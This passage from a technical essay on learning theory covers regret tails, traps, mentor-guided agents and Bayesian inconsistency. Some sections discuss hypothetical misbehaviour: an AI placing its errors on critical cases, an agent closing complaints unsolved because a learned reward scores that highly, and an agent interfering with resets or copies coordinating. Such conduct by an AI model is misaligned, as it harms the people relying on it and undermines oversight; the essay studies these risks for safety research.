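If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent is ½. The chance of neglecting the better option for most of a million rounds rises from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. Expected regret then grows roughly as √T or faster, rather than as ln T.

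Any underestimate of the variance makes expected regret eventually grow as a power of T, but when the error is small this can take a very large number of rounds to matter. If the true variance is 10% higher than estimated, the power is 1/11, and ignoring constants, T^(1/11) doesn't overtake ln T until about 5 × 10¹⁷ rounds. An error of that size will probably never matter in practice, although an error of 100% matters immediately.

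Clustered harms have a similar effect, even if the designer gets every average right. Fan and Glynn consider a best option that succeeds 80% of the time and another that succeeds 70%. If successes are independent, the exponent is 1.34. If the best option succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success but only 50% of the time after a failure, its average is still 80%, but the exponent drops to 0.58. Over 10,000 rounds, this raises the chance of neglecting the best option for most of the run from about one in 230,000 to about one in 210, again ignoring constants. Real failures often cluster, for instance when a supplier's system is down for an afternoon.

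### Paying for a lighter tail

The remedy is to explore more. KL-UCB stops trying an option when the evidence against it reaches a certain strength. Fan and Glynn raise that threshold by a factor of 1 + b, which makes the tail exponent at least 1 + b and multiplies expected regret by 1 + b. In the example with normal rewards, setting b = 1 doubles expected regret over a million rounds from about 276 to about 553, and reduces the chance of neglecting the better option for most of the run from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. It also keeps regret logarithmic even if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

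This increase in expected regret is the smallest possible, because any algorithm with a tail exponent of 1 + b on every problem in the class must have an expected regret at least 1 + b times the minimum.

Fan and Glynn's simulations, all with only two options, agree with the theory over a few thousand rounds. In one test, the options had normal rewards with means of 0.1 and 0, and Fan and Glynn counted the runs in which KL-UCB used the worse option at least 80% of the time. The measured exponent approached 1 when the assumed variance was right, and ¼ when the true variance was four times the assumed one. With an exponent of ¼, about one run in ten would fail in this way over 10,000 rounds. For yes-or-no rewards with success rates of 50% and 40%, the theory predicts an exponent of 1.36, and the simulation came close to that within 5,000 rounds. Setting b to 0.75 gave the expected exponent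 of 1.75.

A designer who accepts a much worse average can get a far lighter tail. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) derives the best possible tradeoff. If expected regret on each fixed problem is allowed to grow as T^β, the chance of a large loss can shrink as fast as e^(−T^β), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With β = ½ and 10,000 rounds, the chance of a disastrous run is of the order of e^(−100) instead of one in 10,000, but expected regret is of the order of 100 instead of 9, so the algorithm ranks worse by the usual measure.

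The agent has to know T in advance to get this rate, and many deployed agents have no planned end. If an agent doesn't know T, its chance of losing more than x on a fixed problem can shrink only about as fast as e^(−x^β). With β = ¼ and 100 million rounds, the chance of losing more than 10,000 is on the order of e^(−100) for an agent that knows when it will stop and e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, for one that doesn't.

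Most of these results assume that the designer knows a good deal about the rewards, for example that they are normal with a known variance. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) assume much less. They study a version of UCB that has the best possible expected regret on a very broad class of rewards, including all those between two known limits, and prove that its tail is no heavier than about 1/x. This adds little for losses proportional to T, because logarithmic expected regret already implies it. The tail might also be lighter than 1/x, because Fan and Glynn's lower bound matches 1/x only under a narrow condition, which fails for this broader class. Panda and Agrawal find the tail's exact exponent when rewards can take only a known, finite list of values, such as when a payment can lose only £0, £100 or £100,000. The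 exact exponent is still unknown when the payment can lose any amount from £0 to £100,000.

### Errors that fall where they do most harm

Tail bounds address errors due to chance, but a capable AI system may also make errors for other reasons. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε over some distribution of cases and treats the failures as random. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to control which cases it fails on.

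Suppose an agent handles a million requests with an error rate of 0.1%, and 100 of the requests are payments large enough to ruin the company. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, there is about a 10% chance that the agent gets at least one large payment wrong. If the agent chooses where to err, it can get all 100 wrong, along with 900 other requests, and still have an error rate of 0.1%.

If critical cases make up a share s of all cases, an overall error rate of ε guarantees only that the error rate on critical cases is at most ε/s. Here s is one in 10,000, so an overall error rate of 0.1% guarantees nothing about the large payments. To be sure that at most 1% of the large payments go wrong, the company would need an overall error rate of one in a million, which would take about three million error-free trials to confirm.

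An agent can place its errors like this only if it can recognise the critical cases. But errors may also be concentrated in those cases without any intent, because critical cases tend to be rare and a model has usually seen few of them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the human judges who provide the training signal may be less likely to err when the stakes are high, in which case the remaining errors would mostly be harmless. They also think that a proven low error rate should make us more confident that the system is not badly misaligned. Both points are plausible when people can follow the system's work, but weaker when they can't, since a judge who misses an error may also miss how serious it is.

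Researchers have proposed several responses, which work well against random errors and less well against deliberate ones.

UK AISI suggests combining a large number of outputs, so that nobody acts on any single response. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority of 11 answers is wrong only about once in 3,400 questions. Buhl and colleagues' safety case includes a stricter version, in which the company uses a research paper only if a checking model finds it true in each of several debates. But if the model always gives the same wrong answer to one question in ten, the majority is still wrong on 10% of questions. A model that errs on purpose is likely to repeat its errors in this way.

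*Continued online training.* Online training can correct errors as they appear, including errors caused by changes in the requests. Each correction comes after the error, so the company has to survive the errors made between two rounds of training. If there are 1,000 requests between rounds, the company can lose at most £100,000 when an error costs at most £100, but it can lose £100 million when an error can cost £100,000. Buhl and colleagues hope that similar training could act on candidate actions before the agent carries them out, and that generating many candidates would reduce the losses further. They expect this to help only partly when a single error can be catastrophic.

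*Restriction to low-stakes uses.* The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage. The debate safety case, which concerns an AI research agent, applies only to such settings. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and has an error rate of 0.1%, it can take about ten bad actions, so the research is safe if sabotaging it would require 50 bad actions.

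This calculation requires the error rate to hold within each session. Over 1,000 such sessions, an average rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 errors, enough to make every action in one session bad. The debate safety case relies on resets and retraining to stop bad actions from accumulating in this way, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so that it could do the same harm with fewer bad actions. The restriction also excludes many of the uses for which people most want a guarantee.

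A programming task may have a huge number of correct solutions, and even an agent that makes no errors could pick one that will be easy to exploit later. A success rate can't measure this danger, because every correct solution counts as a success. UK AISI asks for an "unexploitable search" algorithm, which would choose among acceptable solutions with the right kind of randomness.

The most direct approach is to design for the worst placement of errors. In the discussion below the agenda, a member of the team describes how this could work for the human judges in a debate. The protocol assumes that the judges are wrong on a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones. It then checks whether errors on any set of questions of that size could reverse the conclusion, and reports uncertainty if so. This still requires a trustworthy value for ε, but it no longer matters where the errors are.

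### When an optimiser finds the errors

Errors can also end up in the worst places without a scheming agent, if the agent maximises a learned reward. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an action, and then train the agent to get high predicted ratings. The reward model's error is averaged over its training data, but the agent favours the actions with the highest predicted ratings, and the model may be wrong about exactly those actions.

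*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks when a small error in the reward leads to small regret. It lists the paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, whose subtitle states that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

Suppose an agent can handle a complaint in many ways, the best of which is worth 0.9. Closing the complaint without solving it is worth 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The model scores every other way correctly. If closing makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples, the model's average error is only 0.0001. But the agent picks the way with the highest score, so it closes every complaint and loses 0.9 each time, or 900,000 over a million complaints.

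The outcome depends on how well the data cover the actions the agent might choose. If every action makes up at least a share d of the data, an error of e on any of them adds at least d × e to the average error. With an average error of ε, the agent's regret per decision is therefore at most ε/d. In the example this is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, so the bound rules nothing out. A low enough training error guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on how rare the rarest action is. To keep regret below 0.01, the average error would have to be below one in a million. If the agent instead chose plans made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions, there would be about a million plans. The rarest would make up at most one in a million of the data, and the average error would have to be below about one in 100 million for the same guarantee.

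Developers can also restrict the agent. If it may choose each action at most w times as often as that action occurs in the data, its regret compared with the best policy under the same restriction is at most 2wε. With w = 10, this is 0.002, and the agent in the example could close at most 0.1% of complaints without solving them. The restriction also keeps the agent close to what people already do. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that developers will want to go further, because maximising a reward, or something very like it, is the only way to get abilities that people don't already have. A chess program that imitates strong players can become slightly better than they are, but it can invent new strategies only by playing to win.

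It is also unclear how to measure the error in a reward. If a reward R lies between 0 and 1, then 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R never differ by more than 0.002, but they rank all policies in opposite order. R and 1,000 × R can differ by 999, yet they rank all policies the same way. So whether an error is small depends on the size of the differences between the options being compared. If two procedures have harm rates of 1% and 2%, an error of slightly more than half a percentage point on each can make the agent prefer the worse one. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks for a better measure of distance between rewards and a regret bound in terms of it. It also asks whether performance falls gradually or suddenly as the distance grows, and how this depends on how hard the agent optimises.

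### Where an average is enough

A company can use an average guarantee if it could afford the errors the guarantee allows, even if they all fell where they cost the most. To check this, it can multiply the number of errors by the most that one error can cost. For example, an agent that sorts a million messages with an error rate of 0.1% misfiles 1,000 of them. If each costs £5 to correct, the total is £5,000, whichever messages are misfiled.

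Tail bounds are necessary when each decision is minor but somebody depends on a single run. Patients in a clinical trial gain nothing from good results in other trials that used the same algorithm. The same applies to a company that lets one agent learn and then copies it to 10,000 clients, because an unlucky start would affect all of them. In both cases, an algorithm with a lighter tail is the better choice even if its expected regret is higher.

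A tail bound doesn't help if one decision can do great damage and the agent might seek out the errors or its training might select for them. If each of the 1,000 errors could be a wrong payment of £100,000, they could cost the company £100 million. It then needs a separate bound for large payments, or a rule that the agent cannot make them alone.

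## When mistakes cannot be undone

A rule that stops an agent from making large payments on its own protects a company only if somebody knew beforehand that large payments were dangerous. If nobody knows which actions lead to a trap, the agent has to find out, but it can't safely do so by trying them.

### Two environments

In Kosoy's example of a trap, an agent earns 1 per step until it takes action b, and 0 forever afterwards. We can add a second environment in which actions a and b swap roles. An agent that might be in either environment has to choose its first action without any data. If it chooses a with probability p, it falls into the trap on that step with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more, so every algorithm has an expected regret of at least about T/2 over T steps in at least one of the two environments.

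Faster learning would not help, because a single action already reveals which environment the agent is in, and an agent that chose wrongly can no longer use that information. In the password game, by contrast, each mistake was harmless but revealed almost nothing. A prior doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that is 99% sure it is in the first environment will choose a, and will lose everything if it is in the second.

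*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classifies earlier theorems by the assumption they use to avoid it. Most assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. Others assume that it has prior knowledge, such as a policy that is certain to be safe. A few assume that it can ask for help.

### Definitions that overlook traps

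Some guarantees seem to need none of these assumptions only because they ignore the loss from irreversible mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter noted, for example, that an agent in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal.

Regret can have the same defect. Researchers often divide an agent's life into episodes. If the environment resets after each one, as a video game does, the agent loses at most one episode's reward to a trap. Without resets, some definitions of regret compare the agent in each episode with a policy that acts optimally from wherever the agent is. Suppose an agent enters a trap at the start of the first of 1,000 episodes and earns nothing from then on. It loses the reward from all 1,000 compared with a policy that avoids the trap, but this measure counts only the first episode's loss, because no policy could earn anything from inside the trap in the other 999.

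Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this sense for a general enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery, if no simulator reflects all the details that matter.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

An agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, shows that asymptotic optimality also comes close to requiring an agent to fall into one.

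The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to near-maximal reward forever. An event is *accessible* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

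1. Suppose that in some recurring situation, the agent takes a certain action only n times and then never again.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent takes that action there once more, and that then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable.
3. The agent makes the same observations in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower, and the shortfall does not shrink to zero. So the agent is not strongly optimal there.
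4. A strongly optimal agent must therefore take every action in every recurring situation infinitely often. Applying the argument to one more action at a time extends this to computable plans of any length.
5. If one of these plans causes the event with a probability of at least 1% each time, the chance that the event has not happened after m attempts is at most 0.99^m. This is about 5% after 300 attempts, and it goes to zero.

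As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he could never be sure without jumping. Step 2 puts the agent in the same position for every action it has given up. The pessimistic agent avoids new events because of a hypothesis of the same form, with a reward of 0 forever instead of 1.

Now let the event be "the agent is destroyed". Either the agent is eventually destroyed, or it reaches a point after which nothing it could do would destroy it. The second outcome is harmless for a chess program, but an autopilot that cannot crash the aircraft probably no longer controls it, so Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent "incapacitated". They don't have to define destruction, because the theorem covers every event. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it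 observes.

The result for weak asymptotic optimality is slightly milder, because the agent's shortfall only has to vanish on average, so it can neglect increasingly rare situations. Here, every event either happens or stops being accessible in situations that make up a positive share of all steps. If the only opportunities for self-destruction came at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent could survive them all.

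Theorists already knew that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in trap-free environments fall into traps when there are any. But sublinear regret is a demanding standard, since the agent has to do about as well as was possible from the beginning. Asymptotic optimality only requires the agent to do as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up, and even this weaker standard is too demanding in a dangerous world.

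### Objections to the theorem

Violating the "no heaven" assumption is not a promising way to avoid the problem. Designers could arrange for the agent to receive maximal reward forever, and an agent that recognised this could stop exploring, but this would in effect freeze its policy. Besides, the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, try everything whether or not there is a heaven.

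A better objection is that the class of environments is too broad. In a forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader argued that people don't need such exhaustive exploration because they know that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. The author who had posted the paper replied that we are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The reader has a point, since the proof fails if designers can exclude the second environment in step 2. But to exclude it they need to know that the untried action has no such reward, and the agent in the two-environment example lacks that kind of knowledge.

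The theorem is also a limit result and doesn't specify when the agent will try a dangerous plan. An agent that tried each dangerous plan once in a billion years would satisfy it. However, that agent would also need billions of years to discover that one of those plans was its best option, so its optimality would be of little use in the meantime.

Another reader asked why designers shouldn't use a Bayes-optimal agent, which stops exploring when the expected gain is too small. In an example from Cohen, Catt and Hutter, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never becomes rewarding. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 25% chance that the second action is already rewarding, trying it once at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100,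 the agent is at least 99% sure that the action will never be rewarding. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

This is reasonable behaviour, and it violates asymptotic optimality. But how much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its prior, and a dogmatic prior can make it do almost anything. In the forum discussion, the author therefore suggested adding something like a parent, who could guide the agent to places where it can learn at less risk. Parents do this by letting small children explore where they might break an arm but are unlikely to break their neck.

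### Mentee

In the discussion, the author advised: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." The agent should leave exploring to somebody it can trust. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that does this. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs. At other times a mentor acts in its place, which is more likely when Mentee expects to learn a lot about the environment or the mentor from watching the mentor for a while.

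As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that Mentee defers goes to zero. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. The proof requires the mentor's true policy to be among those that Mentee considers. Deferring makes only the exploration safe. Mentee may still generalise badly from what it has seen and walk into a trap while doing what it thinks best. The pessimistic agent's additional theorem addresses this danger.

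The researchers tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. Other squares gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random while avoiding them. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, while deferring to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The comparison with the other agents favours Mentee because they had no mentor. Its advantage over the mentor is more informative because it shows that an agent can learn to perform well from someone who is safe but not skilled.

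### Delegating to a safe mentor

Mentee's guarantee holds only in the limit, and its benchmark is the mentor. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning has a regret bound, and its benchmark is the best possible policy. In return, it makes stronger assumptions about the environment, which has to be one of N known MDPs with finitely many states and actions. It also assumes two things about the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor:

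- The mentor never takes an action that gives up long-run reward, so it never enters a trap.
- In every state, the mentor takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than some ε.

A mentor qualifies, with ε just under 1%, if they take the best action one time in a hundred and a harmless action the rest of the time.

1. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes both an environment and how the mentor behaves in it.
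2. At regular intervals, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities. It then plans to do what would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the mentor might take this action according to every one of them, the agent takes it. If the mentor would never take it according to even one of them, the agent lets the mentor choose.
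4. It updates the probabilities after each step, and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

Anything the mentor might do is safe, so an action that passes the check in step 3 is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. Each delegation also gives the agent information, because the mentor takes the planned action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent drew, but never takes it under some other hypothesis. Seeing the mentor take the action rules out the second hypothesis, whereas the first becomes less likely if the mentor keeps choosing something else. In the two-environment example, the agent lets the mentor take the first action, sees which action it takes, and never has to delegate again.

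Let A be the number of actions, and let t measure how much a recoverable mistake can cost. Kosoy proves that for each of the N hypotheses,

regret ≤ C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

for some constant C, if γ is close enough to 1. Regret here is normalised to lie between 0 and 1, so it is roughly the average loss per step over the agent's planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The fourth root of N⁶ is N^(3/2). A factor of N out of this comes from converting an average over hypotheses into a bound for each one.

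An agent with a longer horizon is more cautious because it uses a lower threshold for dropping hypotheses. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon, except with a small probability that the bound doesn't cover.

The regret bound limits the risk of traps but does not eliminate it, because the agent may drop the true hypothesis after a run of misleading evidence. A normalised regret of 0.1 is compatible with a 10% chance of entering a trap at the start and losing everything.

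### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A list of N finite MDPs is a poor model of a hospital or a road, where an agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced the list with an assumption about similarity.

In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The total risk now has to go to zero, not just the average risk per step. If the average risk falls as 1/√T, for example, it is one in a thousand when T is a million, and the agent's chance of surviving all million steps is about e^(−1000).

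The total risk can be smaller over a longer period because the agent knows T and chooses its settings accordingly. An agent that will run for longer takes smaller risks from the first step. As with Kosoy's bound, the limit describes a series of agents, each with a different T.

The assumption about similarity is *local generalisation*. If the mentor would choose action a in situation s′, taking a in a different situation s changes the probability of catastrophe, compared with following the mentor in s, by at most

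L × (distance between s and s′).

Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a bad measure of distance, and a better measure would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to know how far the present situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering, but it doesn't need to know L.

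Local generalisation alone is not sufficient. The 2024 paper proves that, in general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The mentor's policy must also belong to a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes. One standard condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations in which its policies can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no choices. This condition also requires that no small set of situations can be much more likely than it is under a fixed baseline distribution. A learnable class is not sufficient by itself either.

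The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Its proof has three stages, each reducing a harder problem to an easier one.

1. *Learning from a sample.* Start with an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions when it sees every one of them. Let it see only k of the T actions, chosen at random. It then makes at most about T/k times as many errors as it would in k steps with full information.
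2. *Avoiding catastrophe.* At each step, find the action that this algorithm predicts. If the mentor has taken the same action in a situation within distance r of the present one, take it. Otherwise ask the mentor. The algorithm still makes errors, but each one now adds at most L × r to the risk.
3. *Earning reward.* Use the same agent without any changes. If its total additional risk of catastrophe is at most R, its total reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) × R below the mentor's.

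Suppose an agent's situations differ in only one respect, such as the size of a payment, and that T = 10,000 and L = 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the proof sets k = 1,000 and r = 0.01. The agent makes about 10,000/1,000 = 10 errors, each of which adds at most 0.01 to the risk, so the total additional risk is at most 0.1. It asks about 1,000 questions at random and about 100 more because a situation is unfamiliar.

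If situations differ in n respects, a bound of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) applies to the additional risk of catastrophe, the average loss of reward per step, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. Regret here is the difference in reward between separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so if the agent enters Hell while its mentor reaches Heaven, the full loss counts as regret.

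### How long the bounds take

The table shows when the bound T^(−1/(2n+2)) falls to 10% and to 1%, again without constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions (n) | Steps until the bound is 0.1 | Questions asked by then | Steps until the bound is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 10²² | 10²¹ | 10⁴⁴ |

At one step per second, 10⁴ steps take less than three hours and 10⁸ take just over three years. But 10²² steps take about 23,000 times the age of the universe, and ten dimensions are very few for describing a road junction or a patient.

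Kosoy's bound depends on the number of hypotheses instead. With ten of them, and without the constant, the logarithm and the factors for the mentor and the environment, it reaches 0.1 when

10^(3/2) · (1 − γ)^(1/4) = 0.1,

which corresponds to a horizon of 10¹⁰ steps, or 317 years at one step per second. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes this 64 times longer. If it is enough for regret to be 0.1 on average over the ten hypotheses, and not for each one, the horizon is about a million steps.

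These are upper bounds, so the algorithms may do better than the figures suggest. Each theorem has to cover the least favourable environment and mentor that its assumptions allow. For two hypotheses, the same calculation gives a horizon of 640,000 steps, yet in the two-environment example Kosoy's agent needs one question and has no regret. But the omitted terms can make a bound much weaker. In one dimension, a single factor of ln T would move the point at which Plaut and colleagues' bound reaches 0.1 from 10,000 steps to about two billion. By these calculations, the theorems guarantee almost nothing for a realistic agent within any useful time.

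Traps may contribute little to the slow rate in the table. Plaut and colleagues mention an earlier bound with exactly the same exponent for environments with infinitely many states where the agent can recover from anything. The number of questions is large because the agent starts with no data and has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly.

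The theorems show that traps don't make learning impossible in principle. No algorithm can have low regret in both environments without help, but under the other assumptions, an agent with a mentor can approach the mentor's performance (or, in Kosoy's setting, the best possible performance) while the share of steps on which it needs help goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first such proof for an environment with infinitely many states and no resets.

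### What rests on the mentor

Each of these results relies on the mentor, rather than the agent, to know about traps. Plaut and colleagues' setting allows a mentor with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period. If the bound is 0.1, the agent's chance may then be as high as 15%. Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, but only by choosing actions that the mentor sometimes takes. If the mentor takes the best action one time in a million, the horizon in the calculation above becomes about a million times longer. Relying on the mentor's actions is a serious restriction for alignment, because people would want a very capable system to find plans that no person would think of.

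An agent that learns from what a mentor does benefits when the mentor avoids dangerous actions, even if the mentor doesn't recognise the danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prefer designs that let a person veto risky actions where the person can spot the risk in time. But they argue that in a complex environment, a mentor may never carry out certain dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are long and unfamiliar, yet might not see the danger if an agent proposed them.

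The mentor also has to be available. When the bound for Plaut and colleagues' agent reaches 0.1, the agent may still ask for help on about one step in ten. At that rate, a company running 1,000 agents at one step per second would need mentors who could answer 100 questions per second. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor, but argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision. Plaut also expects commercial pressure to lead companies to deploy them without it.

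Finally, the agent has to notice that it needs help. The theorem assumes that it can measure the distance between situations perfectly, but real detectors of unfamiliar situations are much less accurate. Plaut and colleagues tested several of them in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run to the right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it. The more sophisticated detectors did no better than a rule that called for help at the start of randomly chosen levels. One of the two best methods called with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation, which helped agents that had been stuck for a long time. As Plaut points out, this works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm.

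### Learning without a mentor

Plaut writes of the mentor theorem that "this whole framework falls apart if no mentor is available". An agent without a mentor can still decline to act. In the two-environment example, an option to wait would let the agent avoid the trap, but it would learn nothing while waiting. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) ask what further assumption would make waiting useful.

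Their agent has a policy that worked well in training. For each new input, it either commits, which means following that policy, or abstains and gets a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows how far each input is from a typical training case, where the reward for committing is positive. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it can't drop suddenly as inputs get farther from that case.

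Caution is necessary in this setting, but it is not always enough. If very unusual inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. This is a problem for most standard bandit algorithms, which begin by trying every option. To see why caution can still fail, suppose every input in a run of T steps lies at distance T. Committing might earn 1 each time, or it might lose about L × T at once. An agent that never commits gives up a total of T in the first case, and one that ever commits risks a loss proportional to T in the second. As in the two-environment problem, no algorithm has sublinear regret in both cases.

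Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that works when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It always abstains beyond a distance of about ln T, and divides the region inside into small cells. In each cell, it commits until the results show that committing there does harm. With L = 1 and a million steps, it never risks an expected loss of more than about 14 on a single step. Its regret is of order

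T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (the share of inputs beyond distance ln T).

The second term is the loss from abstaining in unfamiliar cases that would have turned out well. The logarithm in the first term is too large to leave out. In one dimension, the average loss per step from the first term takes about 350 billion steps to fall to 0.1, but would take only 1,000 without the logarithm.

The theorem also relies on a mild notion of irreparable harm. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, an error is irreparable only for a fixed time horizon T. A loss of a million points is negligible when averaged over ten trillion steps, whereas the loss from a trap keeps growing as the agent runs.

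## Do the assumptions hold for trained neural networks?

Every theorem so far depends on an assumption that somebody has to check. Liaw and Plaut assume that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the guarantee for Bengio and colleagues' guardrail assumes that the true theory is on its list, and the debate theorem assumes that the two players are close to an equilibrium. A slightly false assumption is often harmless, and engineers routinely get good results from imperfect models. But in Bayesian statistics, procedures have failed badly when their assumptions looked reasonable or were nearly true.

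### A prior that never settles

Suppose each measurement of a quantity θ is θ plus random noise, and we know that the noise distribution is symmetric but not what shape it has. A Bayesian needs a prior over all possible shapes, and one natural choice is a Dirichlet prior, which spreads belief around a base curve that the statistician picks. Statisticians had adopted such priors because, in simpler problems, they guarantee that the estimate converges to the true value. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) used a Cauchy base, a bell curve with very heavy tails, and proved that for some noise distributions the estimate never converges to θ. With enough measurements, the estimate is close to one of two wrong values, equally far from θ on opposite sides, each about half the time.

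This happens because a Dirichlet prior gives probability 1 to discrete distributions, so any new value counts as a fresh draw from the base curve. Continuous measurements never repeat, so all of them count as fresh draws. For the troublesome noise distributions, the procedure in effect treats the noise as Cauchy, however much data it has.

For example, suppose θ is 0 and the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability. (Diaconis and Freedman start from noise of this kind and smooth it into a curve with three humps.) If the noise is assumed to follow a Cauchy curve, an estimate of 1.73 or −1.73 fits such data better than 0 does, because it is close to half of the measurements and the curve's heavy tails make the other half only mildly surprising. If the measurements split evenly, the odds in favour of either value over 0 grow by a factor of 1.25 per measurement, reaching about five billion to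 one after 100 measurements. Which of the two wrong values fits better depends on chance. A surplus of two measurements on one side favours the value on that side by 194 to one, so the estimate jumps to the other value whenever the surplus changes sign. The plain average of 100 measurements would usually be within 0.4 of the truth.

This is consistent with an earlier theorem, proved by Joseph Doob in 1948, that a Bayesian's beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1, because the probability in the theorem is the Bayesian's own. A prior over infinitely many shapes can give zero probability to the whole set of shapes for which the beliefs fail to converge to the truth, and the real shape may be in that set. This can happen even if, as here, the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. When there are only finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a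 die, the beliefs converge to the truth as long as the prior does not exclude it.

A small change to the prior, using a normal curve as the base, makes the estimate converge for any symmetric noise of the kind Diaconis and Freedman study. But small changes can also do harm. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that a consistent prior may become inconsistent if a statistician adds a little weight on a single distribution. Diaconis and Freedman recommend testing a prior in advance by inventing data, computing what the prior would lead one to believe, and changing the prior if the result is absurd. They proved results only for the limit of infinite data, but expected similar swings at large finite sample sizes in problems with many parameters.

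### A model that is slightly wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, produced a similar failure by making the model wrong. Their learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 factors and has to work out how many of them matter. Only the first four do. The model assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance everywhere. To break this assumption, Grünwald and van Ommen tossed a coin for each data point. On heads, they set Y and all the factors to exactly 0. On tails, they generated an ordinary point but doubled the noise variance, so that the average variance stayed the same.

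The zero points fit the right answer exactly, so they look harmless. Bayesian regression did extremely well when all the points were ordinary, but with the zero points it used far too many factors, predicted badly and was overconfident. It recovered at very large sample sizes, but needed much larger samples with 100 factors than with 50. This suggests that it would never recover if the number of factors were unlimited.

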